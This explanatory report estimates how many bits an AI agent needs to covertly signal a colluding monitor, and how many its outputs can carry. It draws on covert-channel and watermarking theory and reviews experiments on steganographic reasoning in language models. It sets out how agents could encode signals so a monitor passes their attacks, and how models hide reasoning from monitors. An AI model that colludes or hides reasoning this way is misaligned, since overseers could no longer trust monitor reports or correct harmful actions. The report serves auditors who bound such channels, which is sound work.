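# How many bits an AI agent needs to signal its monitor, and how many its outputs can carry

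## What a covert signal between an agent and its monitor is, and how information is counted

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They write and run code, call tools and send messages. They produce more output than people can read, so developers can have a second AI system, the monitor, read the outputs and report how suspicious each one looks. If the monitor reports an agent's harmful action as harmless, people who trust its reports will let the action through. An auditor, who may be a person or a trusted system, therefore has to judge whether the agent and the monitor could be communicating covertly.

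*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as agents coordinating in ways that deviate from the rules the system's designer intended. It becomes secret collusion when the agents use hidden channels that look innocuous. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) gives a plainer definition, in which AI agents cooperate without the knowledge of whoever oversees them. Developers have begun to include the possibility in their risk assessments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a section headed "Limited opportunity for collusion" in a risk report.

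An auditor can catch a monitor that passes everything by slipping in outputs known to be harmful. A colluding monitor therefore has to cover for the agent selectively, and to do that it must know which outputs to cover for. In the simplest case, the collusion signal is a short covert message that gives one yes-or-no answer per output. Hidden reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps of thought in its text in a form others cannot read, requires much more information. The overview post *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* treats the two as similar processes, except that a collusion signal is addressed to another agent and hidden reasoning to the model itself.

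*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* tested for both. The models could not get short encoded messages past a monitor under standard conditions, though they could succeed with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and prior agreement on an encoding. These results are for particular models under particular conditions. An auditor who wants an assurance that also holds for the next model needs a different kind of argument, one that compares how many bits must pass between agent and monitor with how many the agent's ordinary output can carry.

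### The prisoners and their guard

The classic model is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983 and which is unrelated to the prisoner's dilemma. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them, so they have to hide their plans in messages that look harmless to him. Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called steganography.

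In the AI setting, the monitor has a guard's job. But if it colludes with the agent, it corresponds to the second prisoner, and the auditor corresponds to the warden.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains where hidden bits come from by counting how a signed message uses its bits. In the signature schemes it studies, a third of the bits carry the open message, a third authenticate the sender, and a third are unused, so they can carry a hidden message without affecting the rest. In Simmons's earlier construction, no bits were unused, and each hidden bit reduced the authentication by one bit. In both cases, a sender can hide a message only in the choices that the visible message leaves open. The smallest such choice is between two versions of a message that the warden finds equally acceptable, and it can convey one bit.

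To send a covert signal, an agent needs some freedom in choosing its outputs, and its monitor must interpret those choices the way the agent intends. According to Motwani and colleagues, the two must share a set of possible covert messages, a way of writing them and a way of reading them, all settled without open discussion.

If the sender and receiver do share such a secret, reading the messages may not reveal the signal. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, restates the prisoners' problem for AI agents in a simulated market, where the hidden message is whether to keep the price or lower it. Denamganaï notes that if the code is secure, no monitor that reads only the messages can do better than chance, because coded messages follow the same distribution as innocent ones. This is the main reason for an auditor to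 measure how much hidden information the outputs could carry, as well as look for signs of a signal.

### Lampson's leaky program

Research on computer security led to a similar conclusion. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He listed the leaks he could think of. The program can encode information in the customer's bill, because the owner must receive a copy. Lampson wrote that a suitably restricted form of bill cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero takes much more drastic measures. The program can also vary the load on the machine, which a second program can observe. Lampson used the name "covert channel" only for paths like this second one, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

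By that definition, an agent's written output is not a covert channel, because people intend it to carry information. Lampson would have called it a legitimate channel, like the bill. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that the field later came to class the misuse of legitimate channels as information hiding. People discussing AI use "covert channel" even more loosely, to mean any path that carries information when the system's rules do not allow it to. This looser sense is more useful to an auditor, who cares far more about what gets through than about what the path was built for.

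Lampson's closing advice applies here unchanged. Blocking every path completely may be too expensive, and a customer who can accept some leakage can more cheaply limit the capacity of the channels. Setting that limit requires a unit for measuring capacity.

### Bits, surprisal and entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 work that founded information theory, Shannon set aside the meaning of messages. He argued that what matters for engineering is that the actual message is selected from a set of possible messages, so the natural measure of information is the logarithm of the size of that set. With base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and ten relays store ten. A teletype with 32 symbols conveys five bits per symbol, because 2⁵ = 32.

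In most choices, the possible outcomes are not equally likely. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so it is zero for an outcome that is certain and rises as the outcome becomes less likely. Shannon puts the frequency of the letter E in English at 0.12 and that of W at 0.02, which gives E a surprisal of about 3.1 bits and W about 5.6 bits (author's calculation).

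Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a choice goes one way nine times in ten, the common outcome has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and the rare one 3.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The table compares a few cases. Its figures are the author's calculations, except for the five bits for the teletype, which come from Shannon.

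| Choice | Entropy in bits | Surprisal of the least likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome | 0 | 0 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.08 | 6.64 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 |
| 32 equally likely symbols | 5 | 5 |

Entropy depends on what the observer knows. A fair coin that has landed under someone's hand has one bit of entropy for the people who haven't seen it and none for a person who has peeked. A model's text is likewise less predictable to a reader who knows only the task than to one who can run the model and compute its probabilities. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) makes a similar point about hidden content, that a passage may hide a message from one reader but not from a more capable one. An auditor who quotes an entropy figure should therefore state whose uncertainty it measures.

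### Capacity

Unlike entropy, which describes a source, capacity describes a channel. It is the highest long-run rate at which the channel can carry information reliably, whatever rate its users achieve. Shannon defined the capacity of a noiseless channel as the logarithm of the number of different signals allowed in a given time, divided by that time, in the limit as the time grows. A teletype that sends *n* five-bit symbols a second has a capacity of 5*n* bits per second. Restricting which symbols may follow which lowers the capacity. Noise also lowers it, because the receiver can no longer tell every signal from similar ones.

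Entropy limits how much information an agent's choice of output can convey on average if the agent keeps to its usual frequencies. The logarithm of the number of acceptable outputs is the limit if the agent can change those frequencies, and it can be higher, so an auditor needs to know which measure is being reported. Suppose an agent has two acceptable wordings for a sentence and normally uses the first nine times in ten. The entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits. If the agent used both wordings equally often, the choice could carry a full bit, but an auditor with enough samples could notice the change. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) bases its account of detection on this trade-off between sending as many bits as possible and keeping the distribution of messages close to the innocent one.

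### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities, then a sampling procedure draws one token from the result and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Shannon described this kind of source decades earlier, as one that chooses symbols one after another with probabilities that depend on the preceding choices.

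Because a model generates text one token at a time, the surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Entropies add up in the same way. A 100-token output with an average entropy of one bit per token has 100 bits of entropy. If the task forces 98 of the tokens and leaves the other two as even choices between two options, the output has two bits (author's calculation). Two bits are too few for hidden reasoning of any length, but a yes-or-no signal needs only one, so a collusion signal is harder to rule out than hidden reasoning.

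### False alarms and misses

The monitor also has to read the signal correctly. If it fails to read a signal that the agent sent, which is a miss, it reports the agent's attack as it would any other. If it reads a signal in an output that carries none, which is a false alarm, it lowers its suspicion of that output, and if the auditor planted the output as a test, the monitor reveals that it is colluding.

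When signals are rare, false alarms are the tighter constraint. If one output in a thousand carries a signal and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor will misread about ten unmarked outputs as signals for every real signal (author's calculation).

These errors are the receiver's and are separate from those of the auditor's detector. Ghanem's false-positive rate, fixed at 1% or 0.1%, is how often the detector flags agents that are not colluding.

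A channel with a capacity below one bit can still carry a useful yes-or-no signal if some errors are acceptable. Suppose a channel carries one yes or no per use and flips either answer 11% of the time. Its capacity is about half a bit per use (author's calculation), but a single use still gives the right answer 89% of the time, which might be enough for a monitor deciding whether to look away. Capacity limits the rate at which long messages can be sent almost without error, while a collusion signal is short and can tolerate more errors.

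### Two meanings of "bandwidth"

In discussions of AI collusion, people often ask about a channel's bandwidth, usually meaning either its capacity, which is a rate, or a total number of bits. Strictly, as Millen remarks, bandwidth is a property of analog communication and is measured in hertz. Published rates use several units, including bits per token, per word and per kilobyte.

Confusing a leak's rate with its total size can make it seem more or less serious than it is. The Orange Book, the US government's old criteria for evaluating secure computers, suggested treating a leak of 100 bits per second as high, since many terminals of the time ran at that speed. Millen asked in response how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at even one bit per second. The key would leak in about eight and a half minutes, and at the Orange Book's rate a one-bit signal would take a hundredth of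 a second (author's calculation). A low rate therefore does little to stop a short message from leaking. Security engineers have a better limit for this case, the small message criterion, which concerns a message of a given length leaking within a given time at a given accuracy.

Multiplication converts a rate into a total. Ghanem, for example, counts hidden bits per round of interaction and multiplies by the number of rounds to get bits per session. For hidden reasoning the rate matters, because the model has to carry new steps along as it writes. A collusion signal about one particular action depends on the total number of bits that can reach the monitor before it reports on that action. Anything the monitor read earlier in the same session may also have contributed to the report.

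## Deciding how long the hidden message must be

The auditor's first job is to write down the shortest message that would do real damage and count its bits. Without that count, the auditor can't judge whether the agent's output carries too many bits per second or per token, because even a slow channel can leak a short message. At 500 words a page and ten bits a word, a channel that carries one bit an hour would need 28 years to leak a 50-page plan (author's calculation), but it would leak a "yes" within an hour.

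Computer security worked in the opposite order. Its best-known standard set limits on transmission rates, and researchers then pointed out which messages could still be sent within those limits.

### Thresholds for a rate

The standard was the Orange Book, formally the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), it first appeared in August 1983, and the US Department of Defense adopted it with a few changes in December 1985. It grades systems from D (lowest) to A (highest). For class B2 and above, somebody has to look for the system's covert channels, work out the maximum bandwidth of each, and show that a stated policy covers them all.

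*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, tells developers that a channel above 100 bits per second is "high" and that one below one bit per second is acceptable in most applications. Such slow channels are built deep into any computer that serves users with different clearances, and removing them can have serious drawbacks, including slower performance for legitimate users. The guideline recommends that the system be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. Auditing does not slow the system, and it gives the administrator a chance to notice a serious leak and correct it.

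These reasons are sensible, but they don't take the length of the secret into account. The upper limit is based on the speed of terminals and the lower one on the drawbacks of reducing the rate further. The limits still protect long secrets, since a one-megabyte file would take about 93 days to leak at one bit per second, but a four-bit message would take four seconds (author's calculations).

### A channel with zero capacity that leaks four bits

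Limiting a channel's capacity does not always prevent hidden messages, even when the limit is zero. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) described a channel that has a capacity of exactly zero but can still deliver any message without error.

The channel has two symbols and no noise, so each use sends one bit. What changes is the time a use takes. The first takes one tick, the second two ticks, the third four, and the *n*th takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. After *n* uses the sender has chosen one of 2ⁿ possible messages, which makes *n* bits, and the total time is

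1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

The capacity is therefore zero:

C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0

The sender can nevertheless transmit four bits in 15 ticks, according to Moskowitz and Kang. The table gives further figures for the same channel, which the author calculated.

| Bits sent | Ticks needed | Average bits per tick | Time if a tick lasts one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 second |
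| 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.0098 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.000019 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 0.00000003 | 34 years |

The average rate approaches zero as the message gets longer. Capacity is the limit of that rate, so the bits sent in the first few ticks don't affect it. In a second, starker example from Moskowitz and Kang, a channel transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

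They did not dismiss capacity, which is the right measure if the worry is a very long file leaking over a long time. Someone trying to send a long file through the doubling channel would indeed fail.

Something similar can happen with an AI agent. Suppose the agent can choose freely among several approaches in its first message, but the task then determines the next 10,000 tokens almost word for word. The output averages close to zero bits per token over the session, so an auditor who reported only that average would miss the choice the agent had in its first message.

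### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang proposed to supplement capacity with a small message criterion. It states what leak the system's owner will tolerate, using three quantities:

- the length of the message, in bits
- the time within which it leaks
- the fidelity of the transmission, as a percentage

All three factors matter for a short message. Whether ten bits arrive in a second or a week may determine whether the leak is a concern, and a message that is garbled enough may no longer be a threat. The owner can also tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang left the numbers to whoever designs the system, and they described the three factors as only part of what they had in mind. An auditor therefore has to fill in the details before the criterion can give an answer.

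The length of the message also affects what counts as a defence, because a countermeasure can reduce the long-run rate and leave the first few bits untouched. Moskowitz and Kang designed a device called the pump, which passes messages from a less secret part of a system to a more secret part and adds random delays to the acknowledgements it sends back. They considered it promising partly because it not only lowers the capacity but also makes even the smallest message very difficult to send quickly.

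In the simplest case, an agent needs to send only one bit to a monitor that might collude with it, and it has until the monitor reports to do so. It makes more sense to measure this time in outputs than in seconds, because a text carries the same number of bits however fast the model writes it.

A single accuracy percentage can mislead. If one output in a thousand is an attack, a monitor that always assumes "no attack" is right 99.9% of the time without receiving any signal (author's calculation). It is therefore better for an auditor to state both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, which determine how many bits the signal needs.

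### Small fixed leaks and sustained ones

In *A Survey and Taxonomy*, Carrara and Adams (2016) used the point about short messages to classify systems. In a fixed-source system, such as a computer that guards one encryption key, security fails if a covert channel can communicate a small, fixed amount of information. In a continuous-source system, security fails if the channel can sustain a high enough rate. A computer that handles a constant stream of secret reports is closer to this second kind. Carrara and Adams challenged the habit of measuring covert channels by Shannon's capacity and proposed another measure, steganographic capacity, particularly for fixed-source systems.

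A collusion signal needs only a small, fixed number of bits. Once the agent has signaled an AI monitor to cover for a particular action, further bits about that action add nothing. Researchers who study control protocols, which are procedures for using AI systems that their developers do not trust, have made this argument and noted that a single bit may be enough.

A model that hides its reasoning in its outputs normally needs the channel for as long as it is working on the problem. If the channel carries too few bits per reasoning step, the model has to write the step openly, skip it, or work it out internally.

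The auditor therefore needs to limit the total bits to guard against a collusion signal, and the bit rate to guard against hidden reasoning. The rate limit can be much looser.

### How many bits a piece of reasoning takes

How much looser depends on the size of the reasoning. Long multiplication is an example. To multiply 4,738 by 2,965 on paper, one multiplies 4,738 by each digit of 2,965, which gives the four partial products 23,690, 28,428, 42,642 and 9,476. Shifting them into place and adding them gives 14,048,170.

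Each partial product multiplies a four-digit number by a single digit, so it is at most 89,991. Writing down one of about 90,000 possible values takes log₂ 90,000, or 16.5 bits, so the four partial products take about 66 bits. If the model adds them one at a time, it passes through two intermediate sums, which take about 43 more bits. The total is roughly 109 bits before the model has written any of the answer (author's calculations).

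In Moskowitz and Kang's doubling channel, with a tick of one second, sending one bit takes a second and sending 66 bits takes more than two trillion years (author's calculation). That channel is an extreme case, but it shows that a restriction can fail to stop a one-bit collusion signal and still rule out hidden arithmetic that needs 66 bits.

One objection to the figure of 66 bits is that the question already determines every partial product, so their entropy is zero for a reader who knows the two factors and can multiply. Even for a reader who has not seen the question, the partial products can contain at most about 26 bits, because that is all the information in two four-digit numbers (author's calculation).

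The objection is correct about entropy, but a reasoning model also needs room to write its results in a form it can use straight away. It could save space with a more compact notation, but it would then have to repeat some of the multiplication to read the results back, which is the work that writing them down was meant to avoid. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* builds on an existing notion of "usable information" that captures this difference. Encrypting a text need not remove any Shannon information, but it can make the text much less useful to a reader with limited computing power.

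So 66 bits is a reasonable estimate for a model that writes out its intermediate results in full, but it is not a lower bound. A model that could do more of the work inside the network would need less text, so an auditor who treated 66 bits as a guaranteed minimum would be relying on the model being weak at arithmetic.

### Steps that never reach the text

A model needs no text for steps it carries out entirely inside the network. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that write out a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, with models that learn to do this work internally. In one of its problems, the models must work out how long a man who writes 20 pages a day needs to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that writes out its reasoning states that 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60, then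 gives the answer. A model that reasons internally prints only "The answer is 60", as a model with no intermediate steps would.

These were small models, built on a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. But the example shows a limitation of any cap on output, because an auditor could reduce the capacity of the text to almost nothing without impairing a model that reasons internally.

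Ordinary models also do some of their work without writing. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a task frontier models can complete with no written reasoning, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. It also tests whether models benefit from filler tokens, meaningless text that gives the network more room to compute before it answers. Across the benchmarks combined, filler had practically no effect in any amount. Repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models.

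The result suggests that these models gain from a chain of thought mainly because of what it contains. Once a problem exceeds what such a model can do without writing, the model has to put that content somewhere in the text, where it takes up bits. If meaningless text had helped as much as real reasoning, a model could have worked through long problems while writing words that carried no information about them.

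An auditor should therefore test how much of the task the model can do without written reasoning, and count bits only for the remaining steps. The auditor should repeat the test for every new model, because any improvement in unwritten reasoning shortens the hidden message the model needs.

### Whether models can reason in text that others cannot read

The bit count measures how much room hidden reasoning needs. It doesn't measure whether models can use that room, which researchers have tested several times since 2025.

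*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that are easy to confuse. In steganographic messaging, a model hides values that it already has. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a form that others cannot read, without trying to disguise that it is doing so. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one problem in text that looks like an innocent answer to another. Steganographic reasoning is the one that would defeat a monitor reading the agent's reasoning.

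#### Results from 2025

The early results were modest. According to Schulz and colleagues, the best reasoning result in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* was a model keeping track of a yes-or-no value through a few updates. They repeated the experiment and concluded that even the small gain the paper reported was probably not steganographic reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* summarizes *Early Signs* and a 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues as showing that models can reason in simple encodings when instructed to, but do worse as the encodings become more complex.

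In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could produce the behaviour without anyone asking for it. They rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised them for using certain words in their reasoning. In a multiplication task, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the forbidden words with others that meant the same. When the researchers extended the list to about 70 expressions, the model found one that was not on the list.

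Their coin task also tested whether the model used what it wrote. The model had to follow a coin through a series of flips without using the normal words for its two sides. It learned substitutes and answered 98% of questions correctly. The researchers then inserted a fixed value at the first step, whether or not it was right. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A neutral insertion left accuracy at 98%. So the model was relying on the substitutes, and using them in place of the normal words reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

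The monitor in these experiments was a program that searched for forbidden strings, which limits what the result shows about hidden reasoning. A monitor that understands language would probably have followed much of the reasoning, and Schulz and colleagues class it as still legible. The result was also hard to obtain, as only one of three training runs in the main coin experiment succeeded within six hours. Still, Skaf and colleagues establish that penalties on the wording of a model's reasoning can change the wording and leave the reasoning in place. In a separate task about characters in stories, the models also learned to disguise names that had never been penalized.

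#### Prompting current models to do it

In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested prompted models against a stronger monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, he adjusted the difficulty of arithmetic, equation and maze problems until each model could solve nearly all of them with open reasoning but few by answering directly. He kept only the problems that the model had solved with open reasoning and failed when answering directly. The model then had to solve such a problem covertly while answering an unrelated question.

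When reasoning openly, the models solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and problem type. A covert solution counted as a success if the answer was right, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed on the same problem both when answering directly and when writing filler (rows of full stops) first. The covert success rate never exceeded 11% and was zero in most combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with filler but not covertly, and none the other way round.

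Karpov concluded that models fail because of the combined load of reasoning and encoding, not because the channel has too little capacity. In a separate test, he gave models a sequence of numbers to hide, with no problem to solve, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced eight single digits perfectly. This is weak evidence of capacity because the numbers rose in equal steps. Only a handful of sequences of eight single digits fit that pattern, so the message held less than three bits (author's calculation).

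Schulz and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They switched off the models' private reasoning and asked them to track a changing state, step by step, inside an ordinary answer to a user's question. In one task, the state was the position of a ball under one of five cups. Ten positions take about 23 bits to write down. When the researchers supplied the positions, the models wrote almost all of them correctly. When the models had to work out the positions themselves, they got the first few right and did no better than chance on the rest. Both times, they had to fit the same number of bits into the same kind of text, so lack of room cannot explain the failure. No model did better with covert reasoning than with no written reasoning.

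#### An exception, and what training adds

Steganographic reasoning worked on one cover task, a packing puzzle in which the model tries out several combinations of items, so a normal answer contains many arbitrary choices. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 succeeded from instructions alone. It tracked a two-valued state without error through 24 steps, and its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without the hidden steps.

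Schulz and colleagues also trained models for the task. The table lists their results by the size of the hidden steps. The author of this report calculated the bit counts in the same way as for the multiplication.

| Method and cover text | Hidden steps, in bits | Hiding known values | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, ordinary answers | 23 | Close to 100% at every step | First few steps right, then chance |
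| Instructions only, packing puzzle | 24 | – | 100% at every step for GPT-5.5; the other eight models failed |
| Reinforcement learning, short maths answers | 5 | Near perfect after about 100 training steps | 69% after 760 training steps |
| Reinforcement learning, packing puzzle | 9 | – | 100% after about 20 training steps |
| Training on worked examples, short maths answers | 14 | 95% after 500 to 2,100 training steps | 95% after 3,000 to 10,200 training steps for three models; three others never got there |

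In reinforcement learning, the model tries things out and receives a reward for what works, so it may fail only because it never tried the right behaviour. Worked examples rule out that explanation by showing the model what to do, but half the models still failed to learn within the researchers' budget.

The successful models seem to have used their hidden notes. When the researchers corrupted one value in the notes, some models carried the error through the remaining steps and others lost track of the calculation. Beyond the first three or four steps, none recovered the correct values. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence, because the corrupted text was unlike anything the models had seen in training.

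They suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because, for each token, the network must simultaneously read back the last result, compute the next one, hide it, and continue the visible answer. The arbitrary choices in the packing puzzle require no reasoning, so the network is free to work on the hidden problem. They offer this as a hypothesis because they did not design their experiments to test it.

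#### How far the results hold

Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting tests in July 2026 on models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the results are recent but don't directly cover models released since. The 2025 experiments with small models are now useful mainly as evidence of what training penalties can do. The ability to hide a message in ordinary answers, but not a train of thought, has been found across several generations of models. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

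There are several reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The researchers could only prompt frontier models, since only developers can easily run long reinforcement learning on them. Where steganographic reasoning did appear, it tended to be in the more capable models. On the packing puzzle, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters learned it from a reward for the final answer alone, while a 35-billion-parameter model did not. Finally, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to take part in Karpov's test, which doesn't show that it was unable to do the task.

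The channel had enough room in the experiments that failed. This matters most to an auditor because a better model could succeed with the same text, task and number of bits. The failures are reassuring about current models, but they do not replace a limit on what the output can carry.

### Collusion that needs more than a bit, and reasoning that needs less

The contrast between a one-bit signal and a long train of thought is useful, but it has exceptions on both sides. The table gives the lengths of several possible messages, assuming all alternatives are equally likely (author's calculations).

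| Message | Bits |
|---|---|
| This output is a real attack | 1 |
| Which of eight approaches to a problem will work | 3 |
| Which of 16 plans, agreed beforehand, to follow | 4 |
| Which of 1,000 outputs is the attack | 10 |
| At which minute of the day to act | 10.5 |
| Ten positions of a ball under five cups | 23 |
| Four partial products of two four-digit numbers | 66 |
| The partial products and two intermediate sums | 109 |
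| A new instruction of 20 words, from a vocabulary of 2,000 | 219 |

The Orange Book accepted a rate of one bit per second for most applications. At that rate, every message in the table would take less than four minutes to send.

The one-bit figure assumes that the signal arrives with the action it refers to, so the monitor needs to know only whether to cover for it. If the agent has to announce an attack in advance, it must also convey which action it means or when it will happen, which raises the length to about ten bits. Motwani and colleagues assume that colluding agents already share a set of possible messages, which makes the signal much shorter. As the table shows, choosing among 16 known plans takes four bits, while spelling out a new instruction takes a couple of hundred. If an auditor can rule out prior agreement, for example because the agent and the monitor come from different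 developers and have never exchanged messages, then the agent would need to send the longer message. Prior agreement is hard to rule out, though, particularly if both systems are copies of the same model.

Collusion can also take less than one bit, because the signal has to supply only what the monitor cannot work out for itself. If the monitor can already tell the agent's real attacks from the auditor's planted tests, it needs no signal, and limiting the agent's output will not stop the monitor from covering for the agent. Similarly, a model does not need to write out reasoning steps that it can carry out internally. In both cases the length of the message depends on the receiver's abilities as well as on the content, so the auditor has to measure those abilities too. For a monitor, this means checking whether it treats planted attacks differently from real ones when the agent could not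 have marked them.

Each keep-or-lower message in Denamganaï's simulated market is a single bit, but agents that coordinate their prices need to send a new one whenever conditions change. If the harm comes only from coordination over many rounds, limiting the signaling rate may protect the market even though it would not stop any individual message.

Some hidden reasoning is short. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* gives the example of a reasoning trace with encoded hints for passing difficult unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. A model that can read the hints passes far more often than one that cannot. If the difficulty lies in choosing one of eight approaches, the hint takes three bits, and the model can write out the rest of its work openly. A limit on bits per token would not stop a message this short. If such a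 hint would be enough to cause harm, the auditor has to apply the small message criterion to hidden reasoning too, and limit the total number of bits in the text.

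## Working out what a one-bit signal costs

If one of an agent's actions in 1,000 is an attack, the answer to "is this an attack?" is almost always no, so its entropy is tiny:

0.001 × log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 × log₂ (1,000/999) ≈ 0.011 bits per action

An auditor who compared this figure with an output's one bit of entropy would conclude that the output could carry almost 90 such answers (author's calculations).

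The comparison is misleading because the average is taken mostly over actions on which the agent has nothing to report. A "no" has a surprisal of 0.0014 bits, and a "yes" about 10. A sender can reach the average only by encoding the answers for many actions together. A batch of 1,000 answers takes about 11 bits, roughly what it takes to pick out one action in 1,000 (author's calculations). But the monitor reports on each action as it comes, so it can't wait for a batch. When the agent attacks, the output that accompanies the attack has to carry all of the roughly 10 bits for a "yes".

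### The price of being recognized

If the monitor treats certain outputs as the signal, the agent will sometimes produce one by chance when it is not attacking, causing a false alarm. For the false-alarm rate to stay at or below *a*, these outputs must have a total probability of at most *a* in the agent's ordinary work. Their combined surprisal is therefore at least log₂(1/*a*) bits.

| False-alarm rate *a* | Least surprisal of the signal, in bits |
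|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 |

These figures are the author's calculations of how many bits an agent needs to send a signal that contains one bit or less. Most of those bits are needed to make the signal stand out from everything else the agent writes.

The auditor partly controls how low the false-alarm rate *a* must be by choosing how many attacks to plant. A false alarm matters only on a planted attack, because the monitor would have passed a harmless output anyway. With 100 planted attacks, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of wrongly excusing at least one, and at 0.1% the chance is about 10%. Planting more attacks therefore increases the number of bits the signal needs, but slowly, because ten times as many attacks add only 3.3 bits (author's calculations).

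Ordinary prose can carry 6.6 bits in only seven tokens, assuming one bit of entropy per token (author's calculation). The need for 6.6 bits starts to protect the auditor when the task leaves the agent only a few choices. In those cases, it helps to know how often the signal would fail.

### The same problem in watermarking

Researchers who study watermarks have worked out the answer for a different purpose. A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer puts in a model's text so that anyone with the right key can later recognize the text as the model's. With a zero-bit watermark, the key-holder can tell only whether the text is marked. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is called "zero-bit" because the mark holds no information beyond the distinction between AI-generated and human text, whereas a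 multi-bit watermark might also record the model's version or when the text was written.

A zero-bit watermark is thus a one-bit message in the sense used here, and it corresponds closely to a collusion signal.

| Watermarking | Collusion |
|---|---|
| Model that marks its text | Agent |
| Detector that holds the key | Monitor |
| Unmarked text | Agent's output when it is not signaling |
| Marked text that the detector does not recognize | Missed signal |
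| Distortion, a change in how often the model writes each text | Change that an auditor could notice |

Watermark developers want the mark to get through, so a proof that some text can't hold a reliable mark is bad news for them. An auditor wants to rule out reliable marks, and the same proof does that in that text for every possible code, including those nobody has thought of.

### How often the signal must fail

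Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, treated the detector's task as a statistical test and found the lowest miss rate that any such test can achieve. If P(*x*) is the probability that the model writes the output *x*, and marking must leave these probabilities unchanged, the lowest miss rate is

1 − Σ min(*a*, P(*x*))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs.

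The proof is short. For any output *x*, the probability that the model writes *x* and the detector recognizes it as marked is at most P(*x*), the probability that the model writes *x* at all. It is also at most *a*, because if the detector recognized *x* as marked under more than a fraction *a* of the possible keys, a person who always wrote *x* would cause too many false alarms. Each output therefore adds at most the smaller of P(*x*) and *a* to the success rate, and the miss rate is 100% minus the success rate.

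*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three outputs, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a false-alarm rate of 1/4. Each output can add its own probability to the detection rate, up to a maximum of 1/4. The three contributions are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6, which add up to 2/3, so the detector misses at least a third of the marked texts.

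When all outputs are equally likely, the result depends only on the number of outputs. The table gives the lowest miss rate at each of three false-alarm rates (author's calculations).

| Equally likely outputs | Entropy in bits | Miss rate at *a* = 10% | Miss rate at *a* = 1% | Miss rate at *a* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0% | 90% | 99% |
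| 100 | 6.6 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

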